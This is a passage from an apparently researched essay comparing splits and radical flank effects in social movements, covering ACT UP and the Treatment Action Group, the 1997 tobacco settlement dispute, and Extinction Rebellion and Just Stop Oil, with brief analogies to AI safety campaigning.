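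The grassroots movement deserves more credit for the 1986 amendments than for the original 1980 law, because it did not yet exist as a separate movement in 1980. In 1986 Congress increased the fund to $8.5 billion, required companies to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the public, and offered communities grants to hire their own technical advisers, which is roughly what Paigen and Lester had been for the homeowners. The thousands of local groups that Szasz describes help explain why Congress tightened regulation of waste while the Reagan administration was trying to loosen environmental regulation. The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, was also a major reason for the reporting rule.

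In February 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to address environmental harms that fell disproportionately on minority and low-income communities. *Dumping in Dixie* (Bullard, 2000) includes a photograph of movement leaders watching him sign the order. The order is the clearest gain from organising separately, because it adopted a concern that the signatories of 1990 had accused the national organisations of neglecting. But the movement had no majority in Congress, so what it won was limited. An executive order binds agencies only as long as presidents want it to, and this one gave communities no new right to sue.

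## AIDS activism: ACT UP and the Treatment Action Group, 1987 to 1996

Many members of the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) knew from a blood test that they had HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, and had good reason to expect it to kill them. Their danger was more certain than that of the families at Love Canal, who could never be sure that the chemicals had made them ill. If fear for one's own life splits movements, it should therefore have split ACT UP.

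ACT UP began in New York in 1987, after the playwright Larry Kramer called for a group that would take direct action against the epidemic. About 300 people came to the first meeting, and 500 to 700 attended each week after that, according to The Advocate's *Why ACT UP Mattered*. Most were gay men, and most were white. Chapters soon formed in other cities. The only approved drug against the virus was AZT, which at first cost $10,000 a year.

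### Tombstones and a glossary

ACT UP's main early target was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States. A new drug normally went through small trials for safety and then years of larger trials to test whether it worked. People with AIDS objected that they would die before the larger trials ended, and wanted access to drugs as soon as the first trials had shown they were safe.

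On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand demonstrators tried to shut down the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) describes protesters lying on the ground with mock tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested about 200 people.

Members of ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee had prepared for the protest by writing a 35-page handbook on drug regulation. Mark Harrington, who helped write it, had studied German critical theory and worked in a coffeehouse. He stayed up one night listing the scientific and bureaucratic words he needed to learn, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for members. When activists met FDA officials two weeks after the protest, they raised a handful of issues that they understood well rather than forty demands. Their allies included conservatives at the Heritage Foundation and the Wall Street Journal who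 wanted to weaken the FDA for the sake of the drug industry, which worried some of ACT UP's members but didn't stop them.

Their next target was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded a network of researchers called the AIDS Clinical Trials Group. The network's committees decided which drugs to test on patients at public expense. In *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, which ACT UP released at a conference in Montreal in 1989, activists demanded full voting membership on every body that made such decisions. Staley (2014) writes in *25 Years Ago* that doctors at the conference realised they could no longer ignore people with HIV.

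On 21 May 1990 a thousand protesters came to the NIH campus and occupied an official's office, and police arrested 82 of them. Before the protest, Peter Staley, a prominent ACT UP member, had suggested having dinner with Anthony Fauci, the head of the institute that ran the trials, to warn him about the demonstration and assure him that they could still work together. The same few people in ACT UP both lobbied and trespassed, whereas different organisations had done so in the anti-nuclear movement of the 1950s.

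### What the activists won

The FDA made its first concession in July 1988, when it let patients import small quantities of unapproved drugs for their own use. It then allowed companies to give experimental drugs to patients who were not in a trial, an arrangement called expanded access or parallel track. About 16,000 people received the drug ddI this way.

A more lasting reform was accelerated approval, which the FDA formally adopted in 1992. It allows the agency to approve a drug based on a surrogate marker, a laboratory measurement that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will benefit. The company must promise to prove the benefit later. For AIDS drugs, the usual marker was a patient's count of CD4 cells, immune cells that HIV depletes. Epstein thinks the FDA would not have accepted this marker in 1991 without pressure from activists.

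After activists had campaigned for about a year, Fauci opened all the network's meetings and gave each of 22 community representatives a seat on a committee, despite objections from many researchers. None of the earlier movements had gained such regular access to the people it was trying to influence.

The makeup of trial participants also changed. White people made up 82% of new participants in 1988 and 56% in 1994, while the ratio of men to women fell from about 13:1 to about 5:1. Fauci later said that expanded access had not held up the research, although critics had feared that nobody would join a trial if they could get the drug without one.

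### The moratorium

These gains helped some members of ACT UP more than others. The people who met officials were mostly men from the Treatment and Data Committee, many of them white and HIV-positive. The Women's Caucus, which had been working on treatment separately since 1988, had much more trouble getting appointments. Maxine Wolfe, a member of the caucus, recalled that they had to stage a sit-in at an official's office to get a single meeting.

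The caucus wanted the government to change its definition of AIDS, which left out illnesses that HIV caused only in women. Without an official diagnosis, women could not claim the disability benefits tied to it. Officials said they had no data linking those illnesses to HIV, but trials excluded most women and so were unlikely to produce any.

One trial that did recruit women caused a different quarrel. Researchers planned to give AZT to pregnant women to see whether it prevented them from passing HIV to their babies. Members of the caucus, most of them white, called the trial unethical because it seemed to put fetuses ahead of women. Several African-American women who were helping to run the trial denounced these critics, and some of the Black and Latino community representatives called ACT UP racist. The trial was one of the great successes of AIDS research. More than a quarter of the babies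 in the placebo group became infected, compared with 8% in the AZT group. The result didn't settle the activists' complaint, which was about whose health the researchers were studying.

Members also disagreed about whether ACT UP should work on poverty and access to health care. When someone raised AIDS among women or people of colour, others began to ask, "What does this have to do with AIDS?" In *ACT UP, Racism, and the Question of How To Use History* (2012), Gould, a member of the Chicago chapter who later became a sociologist, recalls accusations of "getting off track". Some members now thought that ACT UP should work only on getting drugs tested and approved. Others replied that a new drug would not help a patient who had no doctor to prescribe it.

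In December 1990 Fauci's institute held a national conference on women and HIV, which the caucus had pressured him to arrange. As it ended, three of the women ran into members of the Treatment and Data Committee in the hotel lobby. The men were on their way to a social event with the same officials.

Some of the women then proposed that nobody in ACT UP should meet government officials for six months. Harrington could not believe it. ACT UP had spent years demanding a place in these meetings, and some members wanted to give it up as soon as they got it. On 22 January 1992 the core of the committee broke away to form the Treatment Action Group, or TAG. David Barr, who had been on the committee, found it painful to think of leaving, but he was tired of running a participatory democracy with 900 people in the room. TAG chose its own members. *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis*, a left-wing critique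 in the Marxists Internet Archive, described them as wealthy, influential people who had set up an invitation-only group.

TAG was more moderate than ACT UP in its aims, which were narrower, but less clearly so in its methods. Treatment Action Group's *TAG at Ten* records that five days after the split, eight members chained themselves to trucks outside a drug company in Massachusetts to protest against its prices. The founders were still willing to break the law, but no longer wanted to ask a mass meeting for permission to talk to officials.

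### Short of time, or short of different things?

Members felt that time was short. Tim Miller, of the Chicago chapter, told Gould that the men who said they had no time for prisoners or women with AIDS were acting out of desperation, and that many of them did die. But in New York, many of the people closest to death decided that meetings were their best chance. If a short time horizon makes people more disruptive, they should have been the ones who gave up on meetings.

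Many people on the other side were also dying. A review published by Schneps Media cites the historian Sarah Schulman's finding that all but one of the HIV-positive women in ACT UP had died by 2001. Fear of death therefore can't explain why members took different sides.

Their social position explains that better. According to Gould, many of the men on the Treatment and Data Committee were middle-class or wealthier and already had housing and health care. They lacked a drug that worked. For a woman whose illness didn't count as AIDS, or a man without insurance, faster drug trials addressed only part of the problem. All of them were trying to stay alive, but they needed different things. However, members' sex, race and income had not changed much since 1987, so social position does not explain why the organisation held together for several years and then split.

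Gould attributes the timing of the split largely to despair. Members had disagreed about priorities from the beginning, but by the early 1990s the deaths were accelerating and they had begun to doubt that activism could stop them. They came to see time spent on one group of patients as time taken from another. Some men feared that ACT UP would abandon them, as they felt the government had. Members treated these quarrels as purely political and never dealt with the fear behind them. But Gould writes in her book on the movement that the break-up of solidarity in ACT UP "was never inevitable", and suggests that members might have built more trust in the early years if their shared anger had not led them to take solidarity for granted (quoted in Windy City Times, 2010).

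The timing only partly supports this account. The worst news about treatment came in late 1991, when a new generation of drugs failed because the virus became resistant to them within weeks. Staley told a reporter that he expected to die. TAG formed a month or two later, but the hotel encounter had happened a year before that. Still, ACT UP's New York chapter had written in mid-1990 that hopes were at a low ebb, so some of the despair did come before the worst arguments.

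Epstein attributes the split more to the activists' success. Those who met with researchers learned things that other members did not, and the gap grew with every meeting. The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz called the two groups "lay experts" and "lay lay" activists. One member described a Treatment and Data meeting in about 1990 at which a few people talked in acronyms while 20 or 30 others sat silently at the back. The lay experts had also begun to see the officials' point of view, a hazard that safety researchers inside frontier labs may face too.

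ACT UP's success explains the timing of its split better than despair does. Until 1989 or 1990 the group had little access to officials, so its members had no reason to argue over whether to protect that access or give it up. Despair probably mattered more afterwards, because members who were exhausted and going to funerals had little energy for repairing the quarrel.

### San Francisco

The San Francisco chapter split earlier, at a hopeful time. In June 1990 it held protests with hundreds of people every day for a week during an international AIDS conference. Many new members joined, and the chapter split within months. Like the Clamshell Alliance, it made decisions by consensus, and the immediate argument was about that rule. The underlying disagreement was over priorities, as in New York. Those who wanted to concentrate on AIDS drugs, mostly HIV-positive white gay men, left and founded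 ACT UP/Golden Gate. Chapters in Chicago and Portland soon had similar splits.

ACT UP's San Francisco chapter grew quickly and then split, which fits the newcomer account well. But Epstein does not say which side the recruits took, so they may only have made an existing argument harder to manage.

The group that kept the name ACT UP/San Francisco became interested in alternative treatments. From 1994 it also denied that HIV causes AIDS, according to *ACT UP*, an online wiki article and a rather weak source. The group may have adopted this belief more easily after the members who knew the most about drug research had left. Distrust of AZT had some basis. In 1993 Concorde, a European trial with 1,749 participants, found that people without symptoms who took AZT early lived no longer than those who waited. But that was evidence about one weak drug, and within three years better drugs aimed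 at the virus were saving lives.

### The saquinavir dispute

Concorde created a different problem for TAG. Patients who started AZT early had higher CD4 counts, yet 92% of them were alive after three years, compared with 93% of those who had waited. The CD4 count, which activists had persuaded the FDA to accept as a marker, had failed to predict who would live longer. TAG's members also felt cheated by the drug company Roche. The FDA had approved Roche's drug ddC in 1992 on condition that the company carry out further studies, which it had not done.

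Roche was also developing saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. Harrington had doubts about it from the start. *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (Harrington, 2001) describes a 1992 committee meeting at which he pointed out that Roche had not tested the drug up to the highest dose patients could tolerate, and that most of it didn't seem to reach the bloodstream. The committee's chair and the researcher who was to lead the trial went into the hallway with Roche's representative, without Harrington, then came back and announced that the dose was fine.

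In May 1994 researchers reported the results of the trial, in which 302 patients took different combinations of drugs for 24 weeks. CD4 counts rose by at least 25 cells or 25% in 63% of patients who took saquinavir with two older drugs, and in 33% of those who took only the older two. Roche prepared to ask for accelerated approval.

The trial was far too small to show whether saquinavir kept people alive. In a later trial of ritonavir, a stronger protease inhibitor, among 1,090 people with advanced AIDS, 4.8% of those who took the drug died, compared with 8.4% of those who took a placebo. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly 26 people died in one and 46 in the other, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. In groups of 100, the same rates would produce about 5 deaths and 8 deaths, a difference that could easily happen by chance. The saquinavir trial had groups of about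 100, its patients were healthier than those in the ritonavir trial, and only two people died.

On 16 June 1994, eight activists from TAG and three other organisations urged the FDA's commissioner not to invite Roche to apply yet for approval of saquinavir. Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) argued that approval would set too low a standard for the whole class of drugs, and proposed a large, simple trial instead. Participants could take any of the older drugs they liked, plus either saquinavir or a placebo, and a separate programme would supply saquinavir to the sickest patients. Epstein writes that TAG wanted trials of up to 5,000 people, while Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* reported 18,000. Staley later wrote in the magazine POZ that no AIDS activist had before said "not so fast" about approving a drug.

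Roche faxed the letter to activist groups around the country, and many were furious. *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* (Thomas, 1994) quotes an anonymous leaflet that called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite". Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco information service Project Inform, wanted protease inhibitors approved as quickly as possible, even if nobody really knew how well they worked. Jeff Getty of ACT UP/Golden Gate said he had a space in his medicine cabinet that he had expected to fill by November.

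Golden Gate and TAG had both left ACT UP chapters to concentrate on drugs, and two years before this dispute they had been on the same side. Both were expert, and both included people with HIV. Time horizons may explain more here than they did in New York. Someone whose other drugs had stopped working had little to lose by trying a weak one, whereas someone still fairly healthy had years of decisions ahead and more use for good evidence. Harrington mentions that his own immune system was still fine in 1994. Brenda Lein of Project Inform had another explanation, that the San Francisco activists answered hotline calls from patients who wanted drugs, while the New Yorkers talked to each other. TAG's members disputed this, and nobody seems to have surveyed either side about their health.

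More than forty activist groups spoke at an FDA hearing that September, and by Harrington's account TAG was clearly in the minority. Tempers cooled after Kessler promised to keep accelerated approval and TAG explained that it had never wanted to abolish the program. By February 1995, several of the rival groups had jointly petitioned for expanded access to saquinavir. POZ's *Kissy-Kissy* (1995) interpreted the petition as a truce.

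TAG had lost the argument among activists, but the companies did much of what it wanted. Roche doubled the size of one of its trials to 3,000 people. Abbott tested ritonavir using a design TAG had proposed, and the result was clear enough for the FDA to give the drug full approval in early 1996. The FDA had granted saquinavir accelerated approval a few months earlier.

Harrington believes that the delay to saquinavir helped thousands of patients. The dose that Roche sold was too low, as he had feared. If people had taken it a year earlier, he argues, their virus would have become resistant to it and also to the much better drugs that arrived in 1996. This is plausible, but his own account includes evidence against it. In May 1996 Roche reported that saquinavir, combined with an older drug, prolonged the lives of people with advanced AIDS. With saquinavir, some of the patients who died in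 1995 might have survived long enough to take the better drugs. We can't know whether the delay helped more patients than it harmed, or whether the FDA would have approved saquinavir in 1994 without the letter.

Harrington accepts that TAG made a mistake by not consulting other activists before it wrote to Kessler. TAG's founders had left ACT UP partly to escape long debates with people who knew less than they did, but in 1994 other activists still expected to be consulted.

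### Where the influence went

ACT UP had declined badly by then. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Moving Politics*, a review of Gould's book, dates its implosion to around 1993, and Schulman sees TAG's departure as an early sign of the decline. The New York chapter lost many of its experts when TAG left, but this is unlikely to have been the only cause. The Los Angeles chapter also passed its peak in mid-1992, according to *Anti-AIDS Activism in the 1980s and 1990s*, and in 1997 its last three members voted to dissolve it. Many of ACT UP's leaders had died, and Bill Clinton, elected in 1992, was harder to protest against because he seemed to be on the activists' side.

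TAG, meanwhile, was gaining influence, even though it was a small group with no mass membership. For a report in July 1992, Harrington and his colleague Gregg Gonsalves read every AIDS research grant the NIH had made and concluded that nobody was coordinating the $800 million programme. TAG's members took their recommendations to congressional staff, and Senator Ted Kennedy used the report as the basis for an amendment that strengthened the NIH's Office of AIDS Research.

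So influence over drug research policy shifted to the moderates more than it declined, but that influence had limits. Staley and two other activists sat on a presidential task force to speed up drug development, which disbanded in early 1996 without removing the main obstacles. Epstein also notes that the expert activists had become less accountable to the wider movement.

It is unclear whether TAG could have succeeded without ACT UP's earlier protests. Harrington thought it would have been stupid to hold a large demonstration when a couple of phone calls would get the same result. Schulman thinks effective treatment activism ended when people stopped demonstrating. There is some evidence for both views. TAG got its trial design adopted without mass protests, but officials had learned to take its founders' calls in the years when those founders could bring a thousand people to a demonstration.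 This looks like a positive radical flank effect that lasted for some time after the radical wing had weakened.

After a campaign of several years, ACT UP's other members also got the government, without TAG's help, to add illnesses that were killing women and poor people to its definition of AIDS. They had less success with access to health care, which would have required much more money and a vote in Congress. In 1996 each of the new protease inhibitors cost between $5,000 and $8,000 a year, and patients had to take them with other drugs. Many state programmes that helped people pay for AIDS medicines could not afford them.

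## Tobacco control and the failed settlement of 1997 and 1998

A few years after ACT UP's members argued over whether to keep meeting government officials, American anti-smoking campaigners argued over whether to bargain with cigarette companies. AI safety campaigners have similarly disputed proposals from AI company leaders since July 2026. The anti-smoking campaigners already belonged to separate organisations, so their very bitter dispute was infighting within a coalition rather than a schism.

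### Other people's smoke

For decades most people thought of smoking as a danger to smokers, who had chosen it. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women were more likely to die of lung cancer if their husbands smoked. According to *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, tobacco companies recruited friendly scientists to discredit his study but failed.

The first reports suggested that living with a smoker might double or triple a person's risk of lung cancer. The 1986 review *Passive smoking* put the increase at 20 to 50%, and warned that even this could be too high if some of the supposed non-smokers had smoked. Lung cancer is rare among non-smokers, so the added danger to any one person was small. If 5 in 1,000 non-smokers would otherwise die of it, living with a smoker would raise that to between 6 and 7.5.

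C. Everett Koop, the surgeon general for most of the 1980s, said secondhand smoke was as lethal as radon. Most Americans had ignored radon, but many objected to smoke. It came from other people, as fallout did, and city councils had the power to ban it. The EPA later classified secondhand smoke as a human carcinogen. A federal court had ruled by the summer of 1998 that the agency conducted its assessment improperly (Multinational Monitor, *What's Good for Tobacco Is Bad for Public Health*, 1998), but the local campaigns were well established by then.

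Stanton Glantz, a heart researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, had founded the group that became Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights. Its co-director, Julia Carol, built a national network of local activists. Pertschuk explains in *Smoke in Their Eyes* that they worked through city and county councils because tobacco lobbyists had the least influence there. The Chicago Sun-Times' *Tobacco Settlement Has Failed to Clear the Air* (2003) reports that about 1,650 communities restricted public smoking by 2003, up more than 20% from 1998. This implies that fewer than 1,400 did so when the national dispute ended.

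In Washington, the cancer, heart and lung associations relied on the lawyer Matthew Myers. In 1984 he persuaded Congress to require stronger warnings on cigarette packs, which Pertschuk considers the first time anyone beat the tobacco lobby in Washington. Myers later became general counsel of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids. He belonged to the moderate wing in both aims and methods. Glantz's methods were just as lawful, but he and his allies wanted to bankrupt the industry.

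### The deal of June 1997

In thirty years of lawsuits, no smoker or smoker's family had collected any money from tobacco companies. Jurors tended to think smokers had known the risks. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, avoided this problem by suing on behalf of taxpayers, who paid for smokers' treatment through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. About 40 states eventually brought similar suits. Meanwhile David Kessler, the FDA commissioner whom AIDS activists had lobbied over saquinavir, claimed the power to regulate nicotine as a drug.

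These threats gave the companies a reason to negotiate. In April 1996 the historian Richard Kluger proposed in the New York Times Magazine that Congress protect the companies from lawsuits if they accepted regulation. Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had worked against the industry for more than 35 years and had never considered that the companies might agree to this.

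On 20 June 1997 the attorneys general announced a deal with the tobacco companies, which needed an act of Congress to take effect. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years. They would accept FDA regulation, stop advertising outdoors, and retire the cartoon Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man. If underage smoking did not fall by 60% in ten years, they would pay fines of up to $2 billion a year. Most public buildings would have to confine smoking to separately ventilated areas, although bars and most restaurants were exempt.

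In return, the deal would end the state lawsuits and all class actions, in which many people sue together. Under the full text, published by the National Center for Public Policy Research as *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997* (1997), smokers could still sue one at a time but could not win punitive damages for the companies' past conduct. The deal also capped the damages the companies would pay each year at a third of their base annual payment, or about $5 billion once that payment reached $15 billion. They could subtract 80 cents of every dollar they paid in damages from what they owed under the deal, so a $1 billion verdict would cost them only $200 million extra.

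Investors liked these terms. Tobacco shares rose 15% as news of the talks leaked, according to *The Great Tobacco Bailout*, Weissman's critical account from that summer. Weissman also calculated that the payments would cost the companies about $221 billion after tax deductions. That September, FTC staff warned that cigarette prices could rise by more than the payments required, bringing the companies substantial profits.

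### Myers and his critics

The negotiators chose Myers to represent public health. Colleagues begged him to stay out of the secret talks. Glantz says that public health groups had agreed in October 1996 not to make a deal with the industry, and that Myers's organisation and the cancer and heart associations ignored this. Myers hesitated but joined the talks because he thought the chance to win such reforms might not come again.

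Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights and dozens of other grassroots groups denounced the talks. The American Lung Association, which had once shared Myers as a lobbyist with the cancer and heart associations, also opposed any deal that went beyond the states' Medicaid suits. Glantz attacked Myers in the press and in emails to supporters. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) recounts that one group picketed Myers's office and handed out "wanted" posters with his photograph. The protesters suggested that his organisation expected to make millions from administering the settlement. Myers pledged to refuse any of that money, but the rumour persisted.

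Glantz thought the tobacco companies were most likely to win in a national contest, because they had far more money than their opponents. In a town, volunteers could raise enough to compete, and after a certain point extra spending by the industry made little difference. He preferred to settle the state lawsuits one at a time so that campaigners could learn from each mistake. Mississippi's separate settlement entitled it to any better terms that a later state got. When Florida won the removal of tobacco billboards, they came down in Mississippi as well.

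He also pointed to earlier compromises. In 1965 Congress required warning labels but barred states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. In 1970 it banned cigarette commercials from television and radio, which also ended the anti-smoking commercials that broadcasters had been required to run for free. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks argue in *Compromise or Capitulation* (2009) that the industry gained from both laws in the long run. Pertschuk tells much the same history, but he and Glantz disagreed about whether the lawsuits had weakened the companies enough to make this bargain different.

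Glantz overstated some of his criticism. He said the deal would override many state and local measures, but its text expressly allowed stricter local smoking laws. He had a stronger case about lawsuits and about how little critics knew about the companies' files. Minnesota's attorney general was close to obtaining 33 million pages of internal documents, and the deal would have let the companies withhold disputed documents during a slow review.

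Koop and Kessler also opposed the deal as written, but they did not share Glantz's distrust of Washington. They chaired an advisory committee that published a plan for tougher national legislation. Kessler objected most to the deal's restrictions on the FDA. The agency would have been unable to ban nicotine for 12 years and would have had to show that any new limit on nicotine would not create a black market. Even the American Cancer Society, which was more open to a settlement than most health groups, wanted Congress to remove such restrictions.

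Personal fear explains very little of this split. Over many years, concern about secondhand smoke had helped create the grassroots wing, whose members learned from local victories to trust city councils more than Congress. But no new scare about smoke preceded the 1997 quarrel, which began when the companies offered to negotiate. The two sides disagreed about whether to give the companies legal protection and whether anyone could trust them, not about how dangerous smoke was. The deal's rules on indoor smoking were a minor issue.

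A sense of urgency also did not make people more radical. The deal's supporters were the ones who kept pointing out that 3,000 American children became addicted to tobacco every day, and they cited this as a reason to compromise quickly.

Grief and anger may have mattered more than fear. Jim Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine who advised the states, told Pertschuk that many of the best advocates had lost someone they loved to cancer and had become "addicted to the fight". This is only his impression, and he favoured a settlement. *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010* attributes the later radicalisation of activists around the world to their shock at reading the companies' documents. That shock is more like the contempt that Tausch and colleagues found among some protesters than like fear of illness.

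### How the McCain bill failed

In November 1997 Senator John McCain, a Republican, introduced a bill that mirrored the deal. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a much tougher version by 19 votes to 1 on 1 April 1998. The version that reached the Senate floor would have added about $1.10 to the price of a pack over five years, according to *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress* (Redhead and Austin-Lane, 1998). The June deal would have added about 62 cents. As the cost rose and their legal protection shrank, the companies withdrew their support.

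They then spent $40 million on advertisements that called the bill an unfair tax and an expansion of government. CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* reports that the campaign overwhelmed the health groups' advertising and produced a stream of messages to Congress. During four weeks of debate, senators added tax cuts and money for anti-drug programmes to the bill. On 17 June, the Senate voted 57 to 42 to end the debate, three votes short of the 60 its rules required. A second vote, on a budget rule, sent the bill back to committee.

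Pertschuk's book argues, in Publishers Weekly's summary, that the tobacco lobby weakened the bill but the "killing blows" came from the movement's own leaders. In his view they "blew the opportunity of a lifetime" because they could not agree on what to accept. Kluger's plan had depended on the industry's lobbyists persuading their friends in Congress to tolerate FDA regulation. Once campaigners demanded more than the companies would pay, those lobbyists went back to fighting regulation. Koop and Kessler probably did more than Glantz to bring this about, because politicians who wanted to look tough on tobacco found it hard to support terms that those two had condemned.

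But the votes in June suggest that the industry mattered more at the end. California Healthline's *Parliamentary Move Finally Kills Senate Bill* points out that the only Democrats who voted against ending the debate came from Kentucky and Virginia, both tobacco states. There is little sign that senators abandoned the bill because it was too weak. Myers's own organisation found that consistent opponents had taken far more tobacco money than supporters. That doesn't prove the money changed any votes, because companies also give to politicians who already agree with them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* adds party politics and regional disputes to the causes.

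Even a united movement might not have saved the original bargain. Redhead and Austin-Lane write that lawmakers became less willing to protect the companies after damaging documents came out in early 1998. The bill would also have needed to pass the House, where the chairman of the committee responsible for tobacco represented Richmond, Philip Morris's home city. But the companies might have helped persuade him if they had still supported the bill.

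Glantz agrees with Pertschuk that division did harm, and told Multinational Monitor that the fight had drained resources and damaged working relationships. He said amendments had removed the companies' immunity by June and made the bill worth supporting, but the health groups no longer trusted one another enough to campaign for it together. Redhead and Austin-Lane's summary of the amended bill still lists an $8 billion annual cap on damages, so Glantz may have overstated how much had changed. Glantz blames the groups that broke the 1996 agreement. Pertschuk, who admires Myers, accepts that Myers failed to keep important allies informed during the talks, which made them more suspicious. The Treatment Action Group had made the same mistake with its saquinavir letter.

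### What replaced the deal

In November 1998, 46 states settled their lawsuits with the four largest tobacco companies without waiting for Congress. The other four states had already settled separately, so payments fell by less than the totals suggest.

| | June 1997 deal | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| **Payments** | $368.5 billion over 25 years | $206 billion over 25 years, to 46 states |
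| **Added cost of a pack** | About 62 cents | About 45 cents |
| **FDA regulation** | From the start, with limits | None until 2009 |
| **Class actions** | Banned | Still possible |
| **Punitive damages for past conduct** | Banned | Still possible |
| **Indoor smoking** | Federal restrictions, with exemptions for bars and most restaurants | State and local bans |

The campaigners lost a lot of public health funding when the 1997 deal failed. It would have reserved $500 million a year for anti-smoking advertising and at least $1 billion a year to help smokers quit. The state settlement paid for a national advertising campaign aimed at teenagers, but most of the money came without conditions. Twombly (2004), in *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost To Curb Cigarette Use*, reports that states spent only 24% of their 2003 payments on health programmes of any kind. Some states had also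 borrowed against future payments, which gave them a financial interest in the companies' survival. Glantz replied that the health groups should never have treated the settlement as their money, and should have fought for anti-smoking programmes on their merits.

The higher price still discouraged young people from smoking, and by 2004 the youth smoking rate was at a 27-year low. Local bans also kept spreading. So some of what Myers had wanted happened without the deal, and the loss was smaller than Pertschuk's argument implies.

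Campaigners also preserved other lawsuits against the industry. North Dakota's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, told state legislators that the state settlement released only the state's own claims, and gave the companies no immunity from suits by individual smokers and no annual cap on damages (North Dakota Legislature, 1999). In 1999 the federal government sued the industry under a racketeering law. A judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades, and ordered them to pay for advertisements admitting it. The advertisements did not appear on prime-time television until 2017. The 1997 deal might have prevented this case, because it would have ended the states' suits and prohibited similar ones by any government body. The state settlement also required the companies to make their documents public, which Glantz considered its most important result.

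In 1998 Glantz did not expect the FDA to lose in the Supreme Court, but in 2000 the court ruled that Congress had never given the agency power over tobacco (Congressional Research Service (2007)). Congress granted that power only in June 2009, twelve years after the deal. Until then, no federal agency could order the companies to change what was in a cigarette.

Glantz also criticised the 2009 law, calling it a compromise with Philip Morris that grew out of the failed deal. The law let the FDA reduce nicotine but not eliminate it. The 1997 deal would have let the agency ban nicotine after twelve years, but only if it met the strict tests that Kessler had opposed.

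## Extinction Rebellion, Just Stop Oil and the measured effects of radical groups

The pickets outside McDonald's and the demonstrations by ACT UP seem to have helped more moderate campaigners, but nobody measured the effect at the time. Researchers have since tried to measure it for climate protest by surveying the British public before and after Just Stop Oil blockaded a motorway in 2022, and by testing reactions to invented protests in experiments. British climate activists are also a useful case for studying fear, because they warned from the start that climate change threatened people's survival and still disagreed about what to do.

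### The language of survival

Extinction Rebellion launched in London in October 2018. It called on the government to tell the truth about the climate emergency, cut net emissions to zero by 2025 and let a citizens' assembly decide how. Its supporters blocked roads and bridges, and many of them hoped to be arrested.

Extinction Rebellion's name presented climate change as a matter of life and death. Roger Hallam, one of its founders, told the BBC in 2019 that climate change would kill six billion people this century, a figure that climate scientists did not support. That October, mothers sat near Parliament and breastfed their babies. They were protesting as parents, like Women Strike for Peace in 1961. The strontium that worried the 1961 protesters was already in milk, while most of what British parents feared from climate change was decades away.

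Concern about the climate does not reliably make people support disruption. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) cite polls in which public worry about climate change stayed high between 2021 and 2025. In their own 2023 survey, 82% of people agreed that climate change was an important issue, but only 16% had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil, which was blocking roads over it.

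This is indirect evidence about fear. People can call climate change important without fearing for their own children, and a poll of the whole public cannot show what motivated the few who sat down in the road. The student surveys by Tausch and colleagues addressed motivation more directly, but they measured anger and contempt rather than fear.

### From Extinction Rebellion to Just Stop Oil

In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion occupied several sites in central London for more than a week, and police arrested over 1,000 people. British newspapers mentioned the group more than 4,000 times that month.

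Its most damaging dispute came six months later. On 17 October, activists climbed on top of a rush-hour Underground train at Canning Town in east London, and angry commuters dragged them off. Many members had argued against the action beforehand. Electric trains are one of the cleaner ways to cross London, and the passengers were just trying to get to work.

The objectors could not prevent it, because anyone who accepted Extinction Rebellion's principles could act in its name. The Clamshell Alliance, by contrast, let one person block a decision for everybody. Neither rule gave members a good way to settle a dispute over methods.

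The pandemic then stopped mass protest. In September 2021 a much smaller group, Insulate Britain, began blocking the M25, the motorway around London, to demand that the government insulate homes. Just Stop Oil followed in 2022 and asked the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Hallam helped start both groups. The wiki article *Just Stop Oil* reports that in April 2022 most of the group's money came from the Climate Emergency Fund, an American organisation. A small group with a donor like that does not need thousands of paying members, which probably made Just Stop Oil easier to set up separately.

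The new groups were more disruptive than Extinction Rebellion but demanded less. Just Stop Oil wanted a halt to new licences, a far more limited aim than Extinction Rebellion's goal of ending net emissions by 2025. It was a radical wing only in its methods, so it belongs in the same corner of the grid as the Gallaudet students and the Love Canal homeowners.

Extinction Rebellion moved the other way, announcing at the end of 2022 that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic. It invited people to the Big One, a lawful gathering in London the following April. Berglund and colleagues estimate that this attracted 100 to 1,000 times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest. Just Stop Oil still got more newspaper coverage that month. Extinction Rebellion survived the change of tactics, and according to Mills it helped organise the march about AI in London on 5 December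 2026.

Extinction Rebellion's founders went in different directions, but there was no formal schism, since the groups overlapped and sometimes protested at the same time. Gail Bradbrook stayed when her co-founder Hallam moved on. They had issued the same warnings about the same danger, so they probably disagreed about what would work. This fits the idea that equally frightened people can respond more strongly in different directions, although it is impossible to know how frightened either of them was.

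The British heatwave of July 2022 was a rough test of whether a closer danger makes activists more disruptive. The temperature passed 40°C for the first time on record, and fires destroyed houses on the edge of London. Just Stop Oil had been blocking oil terminals for months by then, so the heat cannot explain why it formed. Extinction Rebellion, the larger group, gave up disruption five months after the heatwave. A single hot summer proves little, but this one did not make Extinction Rebellion more radical.

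### The emergency declaration and the net-zero law

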